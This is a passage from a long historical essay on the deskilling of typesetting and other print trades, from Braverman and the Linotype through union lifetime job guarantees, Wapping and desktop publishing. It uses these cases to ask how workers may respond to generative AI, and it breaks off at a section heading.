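# Does the deskilling of earlier crafts predict how workers respond to AI?

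## What does it mean for past deskilling to predict responses to AI?

Deskilling is a change that makes a job require less knowledge or judgement, or gives the worker less control over it. Historians and sociologists use the word mostly about crafts, meaning skilled work that people learn over years, usually through an apprenticeship, and in which the worker decides how to do the job. Upgrading is a change that makes a job require more knowledge or judgement. Displacement means that jobs disappear. It can happen separately from deskilling, since a trade can lose most of its skill and keep the same number of workers, or shrink to a handful of people who know more than their predecessors did.

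Typesetters, drafters, photo retouchers and graphic designers have faced first machinery, then computers, and now generative AI, which produces text, images or designs from a description or an example. How they responded to machinery and computers may be a reasonable starting point for predicting how workers will respond to AI.

| Trade | What the worker did | Mechanical round | Digital round | Generative round |
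|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typesetting | Set type and made up pages | Keyboard machines that cast lines of metal type, from the 1880s | Computer-driven photocomposition (type as photographic images) from the 1960s; page layout on personal computers from the mid-1980s | Mid-2020s, in layout software |
| Drafting | Turned engineers' and architects' designs into exact drawings | Drafting machines, from about 1900 | Computer-aided design, mainly the 1980s and 1990s | Mid-2020s |
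| Photo retouching | Corrected and altered photographs by hand | Airbrush, from the late 19th century | Costly electronic systems from about 1980; desktop software from about 1990 | From about 2022 |
| Graphic design | Planned how type and pictures would look together | Photographic lettering and transfer type, mid-20th century | Desktop publishing, from the mid-1980s | From about 2022 |

The dates are approximate and mark the start of wide use. The mechanical column is the most loosely defined, since it includes the airbrush, which is more a tool than a machine.

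### Braverman's thesis

Most arguments about deskilling start from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith, pipefitter and steel layout worker, argued that an employer buys a worker's time and capacity, not a fixed amount of work. How much work the employer gets depends on who controls the job, and workers control it as long as only they know how long it should take.

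Braverman drew on Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", to explain how managers dealt with this. As a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company, Taylor estimated that his men together knew ten times as much as he did, and he saw them use that knowledge to hold down the pace. His solution was for managers to collect what the workers know and reduce it to rules, then move the planning from the workshop to an office, and finally give each worker a task that specifies the method and the time as well as the result. For metal-cutting, the first step took Taylor twenty-six years and at least 30,000 tests. It produced a slide rule that gave the best combination of settings for each step of a job, and from then on his machinists followed instructions.

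Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It gave managers control and saved money, because an employer who splits a craft into parts has to pay the craft wage only for the parts that require craft skill. Braverman took this point from the nineteenth-century writer Charles Babbage.

In the second stage of the argument, machinery does what managers had tried to do by giving orders. Braverman's main example was numerical control, in which a machine tool follows coded instructions, then stored on punched paper tape. Three lower-paid workers replaced one skilled machinist: a programmer who wrote up the cuts from the drawing, an operator who punched the tape, and someone to mind the machine. Braverman quotes an engineering authority as saying that the machinist's intelligence "is on the tape". In a University of Michigan survey of companies, one respondent said that training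 an operator the old way cost about twelve times as much as training one for the new machines. Braverman translated that into four years of training versus four months.

Two of the four trades, typesetting and drafting, appear among the examples. Tape-driven casting machines had already removed much of the typesetting operator's skill, and computerized photocomposition then took over spacing out lines and hyphenating words. Drafting machines were beginning to draw plans from tape.

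Braverman thought deskilling resulted from employers' choices and was not an inevitable effect of the machines. A machinist already knew the metal-cutting practice that programming required, and Braverman saw no practical reason why one person should not do both the programming and the machining. In his account, employers separated the two jobs because divided work was cheaper and easier to control. If he is right, the same software can deskill workers in one shop and not in another, depending largely on who has the power to decide how it is used. Predictions about AI based on the effects of photocomposition would then need to account for who makes that decision.

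### Why skill can rise and fall at once

Critics have long accused Braverman of nostalgia for the artisan's workshop, a charge he answered in his own introduction, as Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes. The more damaging objections concern evidence. In *Deciphering Prometheus*, the sociologist Kenneth Spenner (1983) compared studies of skill and found that their results depended on research design. Studies of the whole workforce suggested little net change in the preceding years, while case studies of particular sectors found sharp rises and falls. Both can be correct, because compositors can lose their craft in the same decade as the economy adds jobs for programmers, and an average will hide the compositors' loss. Nearly everything known about the four trades comes from case studies, so by Spenner's finding it probably exaggerates how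 much skill changed across the whole workforce.

Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked the deskilling thesis on theory, evidence and method, and used the computerisation of clerical work to show the method's weaknesses. Others thought that computers could make work more demanding. Lewis (1996), in *Studying the Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs*, a survey for teachers of technical subjects, summarises Shoshana Zuboff's view that computers can "informate" a workplace, giving workers more information about the process and making them rely more on thought and less on their bodies. Lewis places a third group of researchers between those who expect deskilling and those who expect more demanding work. This group expects mixed results, including polarisation, in which one group's work grows more complex as another's grows simpler.

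Whether new technology deskills a craft can depend on the market and on the workers themselves, as it did in retail meatcutting. Braverman described a machine in packing plants that projected an image of each carcass with a pointer to the major cuts, so that far fewer workers needed to know where to cut. But *Technological Change and the Division of Labor* (1989), a study of meatcutters in food retailing, concluded that new technology could either raise or lower their skill and that they had some say in which technology was introduced. Deskilling technology needed a market for standardised goods, which some places lacked. The market may matter in a similar way for pictures and pages, since a catalogue of two thousand identical product shots is more standardised than a magazine cover.

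Part of the disagreement is over what "skill" means. Spenner proposed measuring substantive complexity and autonomy-control directly. Substantive complexity is the level and range of the mental, manual and interpersonal tasks in a job, and how far the worker has to combine them. Autonomy-control is the worker's freedom to start and finish an action and to decide its content, manner and speed. Spenner's later review, *Skill* (1990), described an "emerging consensus" around these two measures. The National Research Council's *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) also treated them separately, and called the question of whether technology "upskills" or "downskills" blue-collar work too narrow. However, Lewis cites a Canadian study by Grayson that found it conceptually inappropriate to link autonomy with skill.

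Film stripping, a job related to typesetting, seems to score differently on each. Strippers assembled film negatives by hand on a light table into pages for printing, and in the 1990s the work moved to computers. For *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry* (1997), Lewis interviewed 48 people in the spring of 1995, most of them at six printing firms in one midwestern American state. A stripper called Samson, who had retrained, missed handling the film and the knife. On the computer he punched in what he hoped were the right numbers, and he felt helpless when the page came out wrong. Pete, at the same company, enjoyed having to solve problems and to know several ways of reaching a result. A stripper at another firm who had moved to electronic work found it "much more challenging" than the old work, which had become monotonous.

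Together, these accounts describe a job that became more complex while workers lost control over it. However, they come from different men, and Lewis recorded perceptions rather than measuring complexity or control. He thought the case for deskilling was strong for those who stayed at the light table, where only simple corrections remained, but "not clear-cut" for those who had moved to the screen. Still, a worker can be right that the new job is harder and also right to feel robbed of control. Anyone who predicts that people will object to AI because it deskills them therefore has to specify whether they mean a loss of complexity or a loss of control.

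### Four kinds of response

Writers on technology use "resistance" or "backlash" for at least four things that need not occur together. Private resentment is what people feel and may tell an interviewer. Organised resistance is joint action, such as a strike, a contract demand, a lawsuit or machine-breaking. Voting is a choice between parties that offer much more than a position on technology. Support for regulation is an opinion about what the state should do, which people can hold even if their own jobs are safe.

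Lewis's printers show how easily workers can resent deskilling while being able to do very little about it. One of the six firms had a union but had still dismissed many of its traditional strippers. Dave, who remained, talked bitterly about lost trust and lost craft, and was taking classes in page-layout software because he saw his job disappearing. The shop steward explained that the union had once run its own printing schools but could not keep up with the new programs.

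Inferring workers' motives from their protests is no safer. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, are the usual example of revolt against technology. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, think that later writers have greatly exaggerated the role of fear of replacement. In Nottingham the workers cared more about low wages and working practices, while in Yorkshire they clearly did want to slow mechanisation. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, favour the historian Alessandro Nuvolari's reading, in which machine-breaking was a form of bargaining, meant mainly to steer employers away from deskilling machines and factory discipline rather than to stop invention as such.

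Deskilling is less directly connected to workers' votes and opinions than to what they do at work. A compositor displaced by a typesetting machine may vote on taxes or immigration without connecting that vote to the machine. Support for regulation can mean support for compensation policies, which help people harmed by technology through benefits or retraining, or for restraint policies, which slow, limit or tax the technology itself. People can also worry about technology before they lose anything to it. Americans worried a good deal about automation in the 1950s, and Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*, an essay sympathetic to Braverman, concedes that fears of mass unemployment were mostly exaggerated at the time.

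The test is whether job changes are linked to each of these responses among people who face generative AI in the same way as in earlier rounds of deskilling. To be useful, the prediction must go beyond the fact that people dislike losing money. Braverman's account implies that workers will object to losing control over their work even if their pay holds up. If displacement is what matters, workers who keep their jobs and wages should mostly accept the change, however dull the work becomes. Past cases can help decide between these two explanations.

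### Can earlier technologies serve as a guide?

Economic historians disagree about how much the past can help predict responses to AI. Schneider and Vipond argue that only history contains complete cycles of technological change, including the effects on whole careers and on the next generation; recent changes are unfinished, and their effects are mixed with those of trade and offshoring. They add that a precedent must match the present change in scale. An economist in 1750 with excellent data on the recent past and today's statistical tools would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution, because nothing recent had been that large. They suggest that the Industrial Revolution may be the only real precedent for AI, because its machines replaced muscle and dexterity as AI developers now aim to replace thinking.

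This argument supports using history to predict responses to AI, but it weakens predictions based on the print trades. All four went digital largely after 1970, when, according to Schneider and Vipond, computers mainly augmented labour. Typesetters were losing their work to computers, but they were one trade, and most other workers were not facing the same loss at the time.

Mokyr and colleagues interpret the record more optimistically. They find that predictions of mass technological unemployment were by and large wrong, because machines could take over only a limited range of human activities and created demand for mechanics, supervisors and kinds of work that nobody had foreseen. They acknowledge that the change was painful. By many estimates, wages in the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the higher productivity. They also recognize that the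 pattern might not hold for machines that can reason, compare and read, which earlier machines could not do, and they call it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would differ. Writing in 2015, when such machines were still largely a forecast, they nonetheless judged permanent mass unemployment very unlikely.

Schneider and Vipond reply that hand spinning employed up to a tenth of the British population in 1770, and that the job losses from its mechanisation lasted at least into the 1830s. They also cite nineteenth-century British bootmaking, where mechanisation destroyed about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs. Much of the disagreement is over whether to count total jobs or to follow the existing workers. The bootmaking totals nearly balance, which supports the optimists, but the old bootmakers, who were the people who might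 have protested, lost out. The fate of existing workers is therefore more useful for predicting responses.

The same cases suggest that past deskilling can predict responses to AI only if the changes are similar in speed and breadth. Speed matters because a slow change gives workers time to retire before it affects them. Two decades separated the first computer-driven photocomposition from desktop publishing, whereas image generators have been in wide use for about four years. Breadth matters because workers who leave one trade need another to enter, and in economists' models of automation, the outcome depends on whether new tasks appear as old ones disappear. If AI reaches designers, clerks and programmers at the same time, they will compete for the same openings. They will also form a larger group of voters, so a broad shock could weaken resistance at work and strengthen it in politics.

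Workers whose jobs are disappearing can sometimes move to other work at the same firm. At one of Lewis's firms, managers retrained the strippers in order of seniority because they did not want 55-year-olds left with no work. At about the same time, the firm with the powerless steward was laying strippers off. Finally, bargaining power determines whether workers with a grievance win concessions. New York's newspaper typesetters had enough of it in 1974 to win lifetime job guarantees in exchange for accepting automation, whereas a freelance illustrator has no contract to renegotiate.

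The four trades are a small sample, chosen because technology transformed them, so crafts that it left largely unchanged are missing. They are also not independent cases, since desktop publishing reached typesetters and designers together and moved work from one to the other. The surviving records overrepresent organised resistance, because strong unions leave contracts, minutes and strike records. This also makes typesetters easier to study than retouchers. The trades differed in the speed and breadth of the change, the alternatives workers had and their bargaining power, and comparing so few cases cannot establish which of these mattered most. The comparison can still show that a general claim is false if one of the trades plainly contradicts it.

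## How did machines take over typesetting, and what did the unions win?

Compositors set type by hand for about four centuries with little change in method. They took single metal letters, called sorts, from a divided case and built them into lines. Each line had to fill the width of the column exactly, so compositors had to decide where to break a word and how to spread the leftover space. According to *Out of Sorts* (Brown, 2022), a history of typographical labour in the United States, most typesetters also trained as proofreaders, and newspaper printers in the mid-nineteenth century could write a whole article from a telegram containing little more than the main nouns and verbs. After the print run, someone had to clean the sorts and put each one back in its compartment, a job known as distribution.

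By the 1880s newspapers had fast steam presses, and typesetting was the slow step. Inventors had already built machines that let a moderately skilled man set three times as much type as a very fast hand compositor. But these machines still used loose type, which had to be sorted back into its cases after printing, and they saved money only if women or boys did this sorting at low wages. The London Society of Compositors would not allow that, so London printers rarely used the machines, as History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded* explains. Some provincial newspapers, where the union was weaker, ran them between 1870 and 1900. A union could therefore keep out a machine if its savings depended on low-paid workers whom the union could refuse to work with.

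### The Linotype

A New York newspaper first put the Linotype to work in 1886. Each key on its keyboard released a small metal mould for one letter. When the line was nearly full, the operator engaged a mechanism that widened the gaps between words, and the machine cast the line in molten metal as a single piece. The machine then returned the moulds to their places, and the shop melted the lines down after printing. The compositor no longer had to pick up letters, space out lines or distribute type, but still had to read the copy, divide words and correct mistakes. Other compositors went on assembling the cast lines into pages by hand.

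The most careful early estimate of the effect on jobs is in the economist George Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), which calculates how many hand compositors the machines could have displaced by the start of 1904. About 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada, and an operator set type four times as fast as a hand compositor, so the machines were equivalent to 30,000 hand compositors. Many machines ran for more than one shift, so Barnett raised the figure by half, then cut it by a fifth because operators worked eight hours a day instead of ten, which gave 36,000.

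Other estimates are higher. Brown says each Linotype did the work of seven or eight typesetters, and the Old Treasury Building, a museum in Melbourne, says five or six. Shifts may explain part of the difference, since a machine averaging one and a half operators across its shifts would do the work of six hand compositors at Barnett's rate.

Actual job losses were much smaller than 36,000. In 1895 the secretary of the New York printers' union reported that fifteen offices had installed 293 Linotypes and cut their printers from 1,512 to 968, a drop of 36 percent, or fewer than two printers per machine. Employers had put many of their own hand compositors on the machines, and these new operators were still slow. Cheaper typesetting also created work. Newspapers stopped buying columns of ready-cast text, which they had used only because hand composition cost so much, and editors became more willing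 to throw away copy already set in type.

Barnett concluded that after 1897 growing demand more than made up for the labour the machines saved. Newspapers competed by adding pages, and book and commercial printers cut their prices and found more customers. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspapers which installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers in 1900 as they had before the machines.

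The years in between were hard because the machines arrived during a depression. In October 1893, a fifth of the members of the German-language printers' union in the United States were unemployed. Australian newspapers also bought Linotypes to cut costs in a depression. Employment at The Age in Melbourne immediately fell from 120 to 44, a far steeper drop than the New York offices reported.

### Why the Linotype left the union strong

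The International Typographical Union (ITU), to which a large share of American compositors belonged, decided early not to fight typesetting machines. In 1888, when fewer than a hundred of the machines were running in North America, its convention told local branches to accept them and to get union members hired as operators at the same pay as hand compositors. An 1889 rule required that trained printers run every machine in a union office. Members were reluctant at first, so the next convention urged them to learn to use the machines.

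Local branches then negotiated pay scales under which printers took lower wages for a short period while they learned the keyboard. Several of the larger branches bought or rented machines for members to practise on. The union also kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903. Apprentices learned faster than older men, and the union wanted to save the places for hand compositors who would otherwise have to leave the trade.

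Some hand compositors wanted to compete with the machine by accepting lower rates. The union's president advised against it in 1894, pointing out that they would have to take cuts of 40 to 60 percent and that almost any unskilled job would pay better.

Printers who moved from hand composition to machines did well. Hand compositors' output was measured in ems, squares as wide as the type is high. In the ten largest American cities, their union rate in 1891 averaged about 40 cents per thousand ems, roughly an hour's work. In 1904 machine operators in the same cities earned about 50 cents an hour, so they made about as much in an eight-hour day as hand compositors had made in ten hours. Many operators earned more than the union minimum. Machine work was also more regular.

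The printers did lose control over the pace of work. Operators agreed that the high speeds made the work far more exhausting than setting type by hand. The union banned employers' output quotas in 1893, but nearly all newspapers set them anyway, and the union dropped the ban ten years later. In an 1894 article in the union's journal, discussed by Brown, a Boston compositor compared two local newspapers that had switched to machines. The Herald judged learners by how much type they set, and readers complained that the paper was barely legible. The Globe set no quota, and its pages looked as good as before or better. A union printer was hardly a neutral judge, but the comparison fits Braverman's argument that a machine's effects depend on how employers choose to use it.

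Employers might have hired typists to run the machines, but typesetters kept the job. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength. One of the Federation's organisers said typists would have been running the machines if the union had not forced employers to hire typesetters. Barnett disagreed. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up, and non-union offices, which were free to hire anyone, also chose printers. A Linotype's output depended directly on its operator's skill. The operator needed to know everything a hand compositor knew except where the letters lay in the case, and had to apply it faster.

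The choice made by non-union offices is strong evidence for Barnett's view that the union's policy succeeded because it gave printers a chance to show employers that they were more profitable than cheaper workers. The union's power also helped. The union was strongest at large newspapers, where publishers feared a boycott, and the Linotype spread first at newspapers. In 1901, newspapers had 4,138 typesetting machines, while book and commercial printers had 837.

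American stonecutters fared much worse with the stone-planer, a machine that shaped building stone. Their Chicago union got every planer in the city stopped in June 1899, but the ban lasted only until a building strike the following year. By 1915 labour-saving devices had pushed about half of the country's stonecutters out of the trade. Planers had made stone cheaper, but builders were turning to concrete and terra cotta, so demand for stone did not grow as demand for print had. The stonecutters also had a weaker national union than the printers, so their case does not show how much of the difference was due to the market. Still, it suggests that the printers' policy of learning the machine would have saved far fewer jobs if newspapers had stayed the same size.

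### Typewriters, tape and film

From the 1940s, publishers tried ways of setting type that required less of compositors' skill. Some drove Linotypes with punched paper tape, so that nobody had to sit at the keyboard. Others replaced metal type with special typewriters that could space each line to fill the column. These were clumsy because the typist had to type every line twice, once to measure it and once to space it, but they had an ordinary typewriter keyboard, and any office had people who could use one.

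Publishers first found these typewriters useful for breaking strikes. In 1946 typists kept the St. Petersburg Times in Florida publishing and defeated the ITU. The union struck the Chicago newspapers in November 1947. A few months earlier, Congress had passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted sympathy strikes and boycotts and threatened the union's power to keep non-members out of composing rooms. The Chicago Tribune had secretly trained twenty of its typists. When the printers walked out, typists produced the columns, others pasted them onto page layouts, and the paper photographed the pages onto zinc printing plates.

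The pages were ugly and the news was often late. The Tribune's famous front page wrongly announcing that Thomas Dewey had beaten Harry Truman in the 1948 election was set in badly spaced typewriter text, with five lines upside down. The printers went back to work in September 1949 with most of their demands met. But in the first month of the strike, 47 newspapers had sent people to Chicago to see how to publish without Linotypes or the union.

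Photocomposition, which puts type on film or photographic paper, improved on this improvised method. It suited offset lithography, which prints from flat plates and was spreading in the 1960s. Once computers were added, typists, and later journalists, took over the compositor's keyboard work, and a program set the spacing and hyphenation that had required the compositor's judgement on each line. Newspaper compositors were left to correct the output, cut it into strips and paste the strips onto a page.

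A 1977 advertisement for the AlphaComp, a small photocomposing machine, pictured an experienced male typesetter beside a young woman who could supposedly match him word for word after only a couple of hours' instruction. Compositors would have disputed this sales pitch. But photocomposition did spread widely with operators from outside the printing trade, whereas employers who had tried untrained operators on the Linotype in the 1890s had given up.

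The ITU therefore lost the advantage that Barnett had identified, along with its advantage of location. Photocomposition needed no molten metal, so it could go into small commercial shops and ordinary offices, where the union had few members. The ITU had never organised office workers, and when it planned for automation it did not treat the people who ran photocomposing machines as fellow printers. Many of these operators were low-paid women. The large union newspapers, which had been the first to adopt the Linotype, were among the last to give it up.

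The amount of printed matter kept growing, but that did not protect typesetters' jobs either, because those jobs depended on someone having to retype what a writer had already written. Once newspapers could store and transmit text in coded form, an extra page took fewer extra hours in the composing room.

### Did printers lose skill?

These changes could have deskilled some printers while making others' work more demanding, so a few well-known newspapers are not enough to show what happened to the trade. Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, used a time series from 1931 to 1978 to study the American printing industry as a whole. They found that skill levels had declined, largely because firms had shifted to methods that required more spending on equipment relative to labour, with computerised typesetting the main example.

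The two sociologists traced that shift to profit margins, which declined steadily after the Second World War. Large printing firms responded by buying equipment that made the work more routine. The sociologists also argued that relations between employers and workers affect which technology an industry adopts. In Chicago, for example, publishers turned to typewriters because the printers were on strike. In the late 1940s the newspaper publishers' association set aside $280,000 to develop photographic and electronic methods.

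Wage data support the same conclusion. Naked Capitalism's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019) describes a sample of 156 countries in which compositors' pay fell by roughly four percentage points a decade relative to that of pressmen, who ran the printing presses. Skilled textile workers' pay fell at a similar rate relative to that of weavers. A decline on that scale can hardly be due to one American union's mistakes.

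However, pay is a poor measure of skill in a trade with a powerful union. Kalleberg, Wallace and Raffalovich (1984), in *Accounting for Labor's Share*, found that union strength raised the share of income going to workers in American printing between 1946 and 1978. Compositors could therefore keep a craft wage after their work no longer required the craft, and their relative pay would then understate how much skill they had lost. That seems to have happened at some newspapers. Lewis cites a 1987 study by Kalleberg, Wallace and others, which found that many newspaper compositors had been reduced to pasting up pages and that their numbers had fallen drastically. Deskilling and displacement therefore happened together at newspapers, although contracts delayed displacement for many existing workers.

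### The New York strike and the lifetime guarantee

Newspaper printers in New York had unusual control over their work. *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, Freeman's chapter on how the city's unions dealt with automation, describes composing rooms where even the foremen belonged to Local 6 of the ITU, known as Big Six. A printer with a permanent job could hire a substitute whenever he liked. Publishers in other cities had confronted the union over new machines after the war, but New York publishers negotiated before installing any.

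In the early 1960s the New York publishers wanted more freedom to use tape and move to photocomposition. Bertram Powers, the new president of Local 6, assembled an alliance of ten newspaper unions, and on 8 December 1962 the printers struck four daily papers. The owners of the other four locked out their staff. Both sides could afford to wait, because all but one of the papers had strike insurance and the printers received generous strike pay, funded partly by a 3 percent levy on ITU members' earnings nationwide.

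The strike lasted 114 days. The printers won better pay and benefits and a very slightly shorter week. The settlement also set strict limits on typesetting tape, banned layoffs due to its use and required publishers to share the savings.

Local 6 then demanded a very high price for further automation. In 1964 it accepted tape prepared outside the newspaper's composing room on condition that employers paid all the profits from the new machinery into a union fund. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer in 1965, the union demanded half of the savings in wages. TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer. The journalists' union was almost as alarmed as the publishers, because journalists would struggle to find other work if more papers closed, while printers could go to commercial print shops.

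The fear was reasonable. The strike had already hastened the death of the New York Mirror, according to TIME's *Settlement in New York*. The journalist Scott Sherman, in an article excerpted in History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike*, blames the strike for the loss of four New York newspapers. Television was probably also a cause, since readers and advertisers were moving to it, though the strike encouraged them. Sherman also calls the result a Pyrrhic victory for the printers, because newspapers elsewhere went on adopting photocomposition. The machines kept improving in other cities despite the printers' veto in New York.

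By 1974 the machines were good enough to defeat a strike. During a dispute that spring, managers at the Daily News produced the paper without its printers. Powers could no longer shut the paper down by calling his members out, but he still had contracts and work rules that the publishers wanted to end. In July, Local 6 reached an agreement with the Times, the Daily News and other papers that guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*.

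The eleven-year contract guaranteed the printers' jobs for life. Each printer also got six months' paid leave, and those who agreed to retire got $2,500. In return, the publishers could automate as much as they liked, drop old work rules, ignore seniority when they assigned or retrained people, and let the workforce shrink as printers left. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the contract by 1,009 to 41. The bargain suited the publishers because the cost of the guarantee would fall with every retirement, while the savings from automation would continue.

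The Times operated 160 Linotypes before it changed over. It printed its last Linotype edition on 2 July 1978, and the next day's paper ran several articles and photographs about the change, according to a Library of Congress (2022) blog post.

The agreement gave existing printers what they had bargained for but left almost nothing for younger workers. Local 6 could no longer bring new printers into the composing rooms, and by 2012 only one ITU member covered by the guarantee was still on the Times payroll. Freeman calls the security that a generation of New York printers and longshoremen kept "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism", but he also concludes that the city's unions generally failed to protect jobs for the next generation. Both judgements seem right. The lopsided vote is understandable, since the people who would lose most were not yet members.

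The Washington Post signed its own lifetime job guarantee in 1974, and its printing workforce shrank slowly over the next 26 years or so. The Post had about 1,000 printers for some 700 positions at the time, according to The American Postal Worker's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003). About a fifth took a buyout at once, and the company offered more buyouts every two or three years. When the last Linotype page went to press in October 1980, about 500 printers remained, all of them retrained to cut and paste. The last printers accepted severance packages soon after their contract expired in late 2000.

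Membership in the national union, the ITU, also fell, from a peak of about 120,000 in the late 1960s to about 45,000 by 1986, when the union merged with the Communications Workers of America. Its branches had given up future jobs to protect existing ones, which left the union with fewer new members whose dues could fund later disputes.

### Germany, Wapping and UTOPIA

After strikes and lockouts in early 1978, the West German printers' union, IG Druck und Papier, won an agreement on computerised text systems. It gave skilled print workers, above all compositors, eight years of priority for typesetting and page make-up jobs. It also protected the pay of workers moved to other jobs and provided for retraining.

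This eight-year priority gave current workers less security than New York's guarantee. It promised no one a job for life, and once it expired, it would no longer stop employers from giving the work to other people. But it kept compositors in the new production process, whereas New York's publishers could employ printers until retirement without giving them much to do. The priority also belonged to the trade instead of a list of named people, so in principle newly trained compositors could benefit from it.

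In Britain the print unions went on strike to keep their position and lost nearly everything. Rupert Murdoch's News International, which published The Times and The Sun, equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London where journalists could type directly into the computer system, and recruited staff for it with help from the electricians' union. When talks about the move failed in January 1986 and the print workers struck, the company dismissed about 5,500 of them. British law allowed an employer to dismiss everyone on strike, and the courts seized the funds of the largest print union for supporting unlawful boycotts.

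Pickets stayed outside the plant for just over a year. The dismissed workers eventually received compensation but did not get their jobs back. News International did not recognise the print unions at Wapping, so new entrants could not get work there through a union. The company had prepared for the strike much as the Chicago Tribune had in 1947. By 1986 the substitute technology worked well, so the company had no reason to take the compositors back.

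Scandinavian unions tried to influence the technology before employers bought it. In the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with Swedish and Danish researchers to design page make-up software for skilled typographers. The union had concluded that bargaining came too late if manufacturers had already decided what the equipment would do and who could operate it.

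Typographers and researchers built mock-up workstations from cardboard and plywood, with slides in place of computer screens. The typographers then laid out pages on them, which showed the researchers what someone doing the job needed to see and control. The Swedish publisher Liber used some of the results in a newspaper system that the Stockholm paper Aftonbladet tried out.

UTOPIA came closer than any of the contracts to addressing Braverman's argument that employers, not machines, had separated planning from execution. It showed that software could be designed to use a compositor's judgement, but it could not make newspapers buy that software or keep compositors to run it. The project guaranteed no jobs, and future entrants would have a skilled trade only if the system sold. It did not sell widely, and cheap personal computers soon made specialised newspaper workstations hard to justify.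 Software designers still use the project's methods under the name of participatory design.

### What desktop publishing left

Desktop publishing took away most of compositors' remaining work. Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984, and two years later new software let Macintosh users print high-quality type directly. A writer's own typing became the finished text, layout programs handled spacing and hyphenation, and designers and editors took over page make-up.

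Workers in the commercial photocomposition shops, which had taken so much work from the ITU, had the least protection. Brown argues that these mostly non-union workers, who included a larger share of women and people of colour than the ITU did, suffered the heaviest losses from the 1980s on. They had no lifetime guarantees in return for accepting automation.

The closest occupation to compositor in American employment statistics is now desktop publisher, a worker who uses software to lay out pages for print or the web. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers* counts about 4,600 of these jobs in 2025. In 1904 the ITU counted 10,604 typesetting-machine operators in its territory, when the country had far fewer people and many compositors still worked by hand.

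A desktop publisher typically has a two-year college degree and gets about a month of training on the job, whereas the ITU's printers had to serve four years before they could operate a Linotype. Yet desktop publishers' median pay was $55,290 a year in May 2025, above the $50,980 median for all workers.

The Bureau expects the number of jobs to fall by 14 percent, to about 4,000, by 2035. It attributes the decline to organisations publishing online instead of in print, and to graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly doing the layout themselves. It still expects about 300 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation.

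## How did typesetters respond to losing their craft?

New York's printers met in 1974 to vote on lifetime job guarantees, TIME reported. They would keep their jobs but lose their craft. Setting type well was only part of what printers valued in the trade, and how much the loss hurt depended on what each of them had valued.

### What made someone a printer

In *Cold Type*, the anthropologist Eve Hochwald (1988) describes New York newspaper printers who had spent four to six years as apprentices. They started with jobs such as sweeping the floor and took classes at the union's trade school one day a week. They disagreed about whether the work took that long to learn. But the long apprenticeship limited entry to the trade, and the classes gave them friends in every major print shop in the city.

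Printers called their workplace union branch a chapel, and they guarded the composing room closely. Helen Zalph, a printer at the New York Daily News, said in a 1981 interview that if an outsider so much as touched a piece of hot metal, the printers chased them off the floor (History Matters, *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*). Many printers also spent their free time together. In the 1960s a labour arbitrator told TIME that their union was a "monastic and monolithic world".

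Compositors thought their work set them above other manual workers because it took education as well as quick hands. In *neither boy nor man*, Pelletier (2026) traces this belief through eight Canadian printing journals published between 1860 and 1900. One of them, *The Printer's Miscellany*, even had a section on shorthand.

Typesetters were also proud of their speed. In 1870 a young typesetter named George Arensberg set more than 2,000 ems of type, or about 760 words, in an hour. *Twilight of the Velocipede* (Wright, 2026) describes typesetting races that offered large cash prizes and drew crowds in the thousands. Women raced too, which helped them press for fair treatment at work.

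British unions kept almost all women out of typesetting, as Cynthia Cockburn shows in *Brothers* (1983), a study of London compositors excerpted in Whiki's *Cockburn 1983*. In 1907 an official committee asked the head of the London compositors' union whether the work was unsuitable for women. He said it was not, and agreed that his only objection was that men already had the jobs. But in 1886 a notice inserted in a Scottish printers' journal had warned women that handling type could make them infertile.

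### Did printers know what threatened them?

The Canadian journals' writers felt threatened by half-trained apprentices, amateurs and "tramp printers", who moved from town to town. They also worried about women, Black, Indigenous and Chinese compositors, and eventually typesetting machines. The spread of literacy worried them too, since reading and writing well had helped set compositors apart. They responded with stories, poems, letters and jokes that presented typesetting as work for skilled, intelligent white men.

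Pelletier calls these defences "largely misplaced". In her view, deskilling and unemployment came from the economics of commercial printing and of wage labour in general, and the writers were attacking the wrong people. Her evidence comes from what editors and correspondents chose to publish, so it does not show how many ordinary compositors agreed with them.

The men were right that employers hired partly trained workers because they were cheaper, and sometimes to defeat the union. In Edinburgh, employers trained women to replace compositors who went on strike in 1872, and by the end of the century about 750 women were competing with the city's male printers. When the men campaigned to remove them, 300 women signed a protest, which Cockburn reprints. The women acknowledged that the men had "a real grievance", since some firms had hired too many girls at or near apprentice wages. But they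 objected to losing one of the few skilled trades open to them, one that women had worked in for nearly forty years. The employers mostly sided with the men, agreeing to train no new women as compositors for six years and to put men on the keyboards of all new typesetting machines.

The men could have dealt with undercutting by demanding equal pay for women and then accepting them as colleagues. But a Scottish union official told the 1907 committee that men could reasonably protect themselves even from women who did not want to work for less. Keeping women out did not reduce employers' interest in cheaper labour. It also left a large group of potential typesetters outside the unions, and employers later hired many of them for photocomposition. Cheap labour was a real danger, but Pelletier is right that the men chose the wrong defence against it.

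### Why a keyboard felt like women's work

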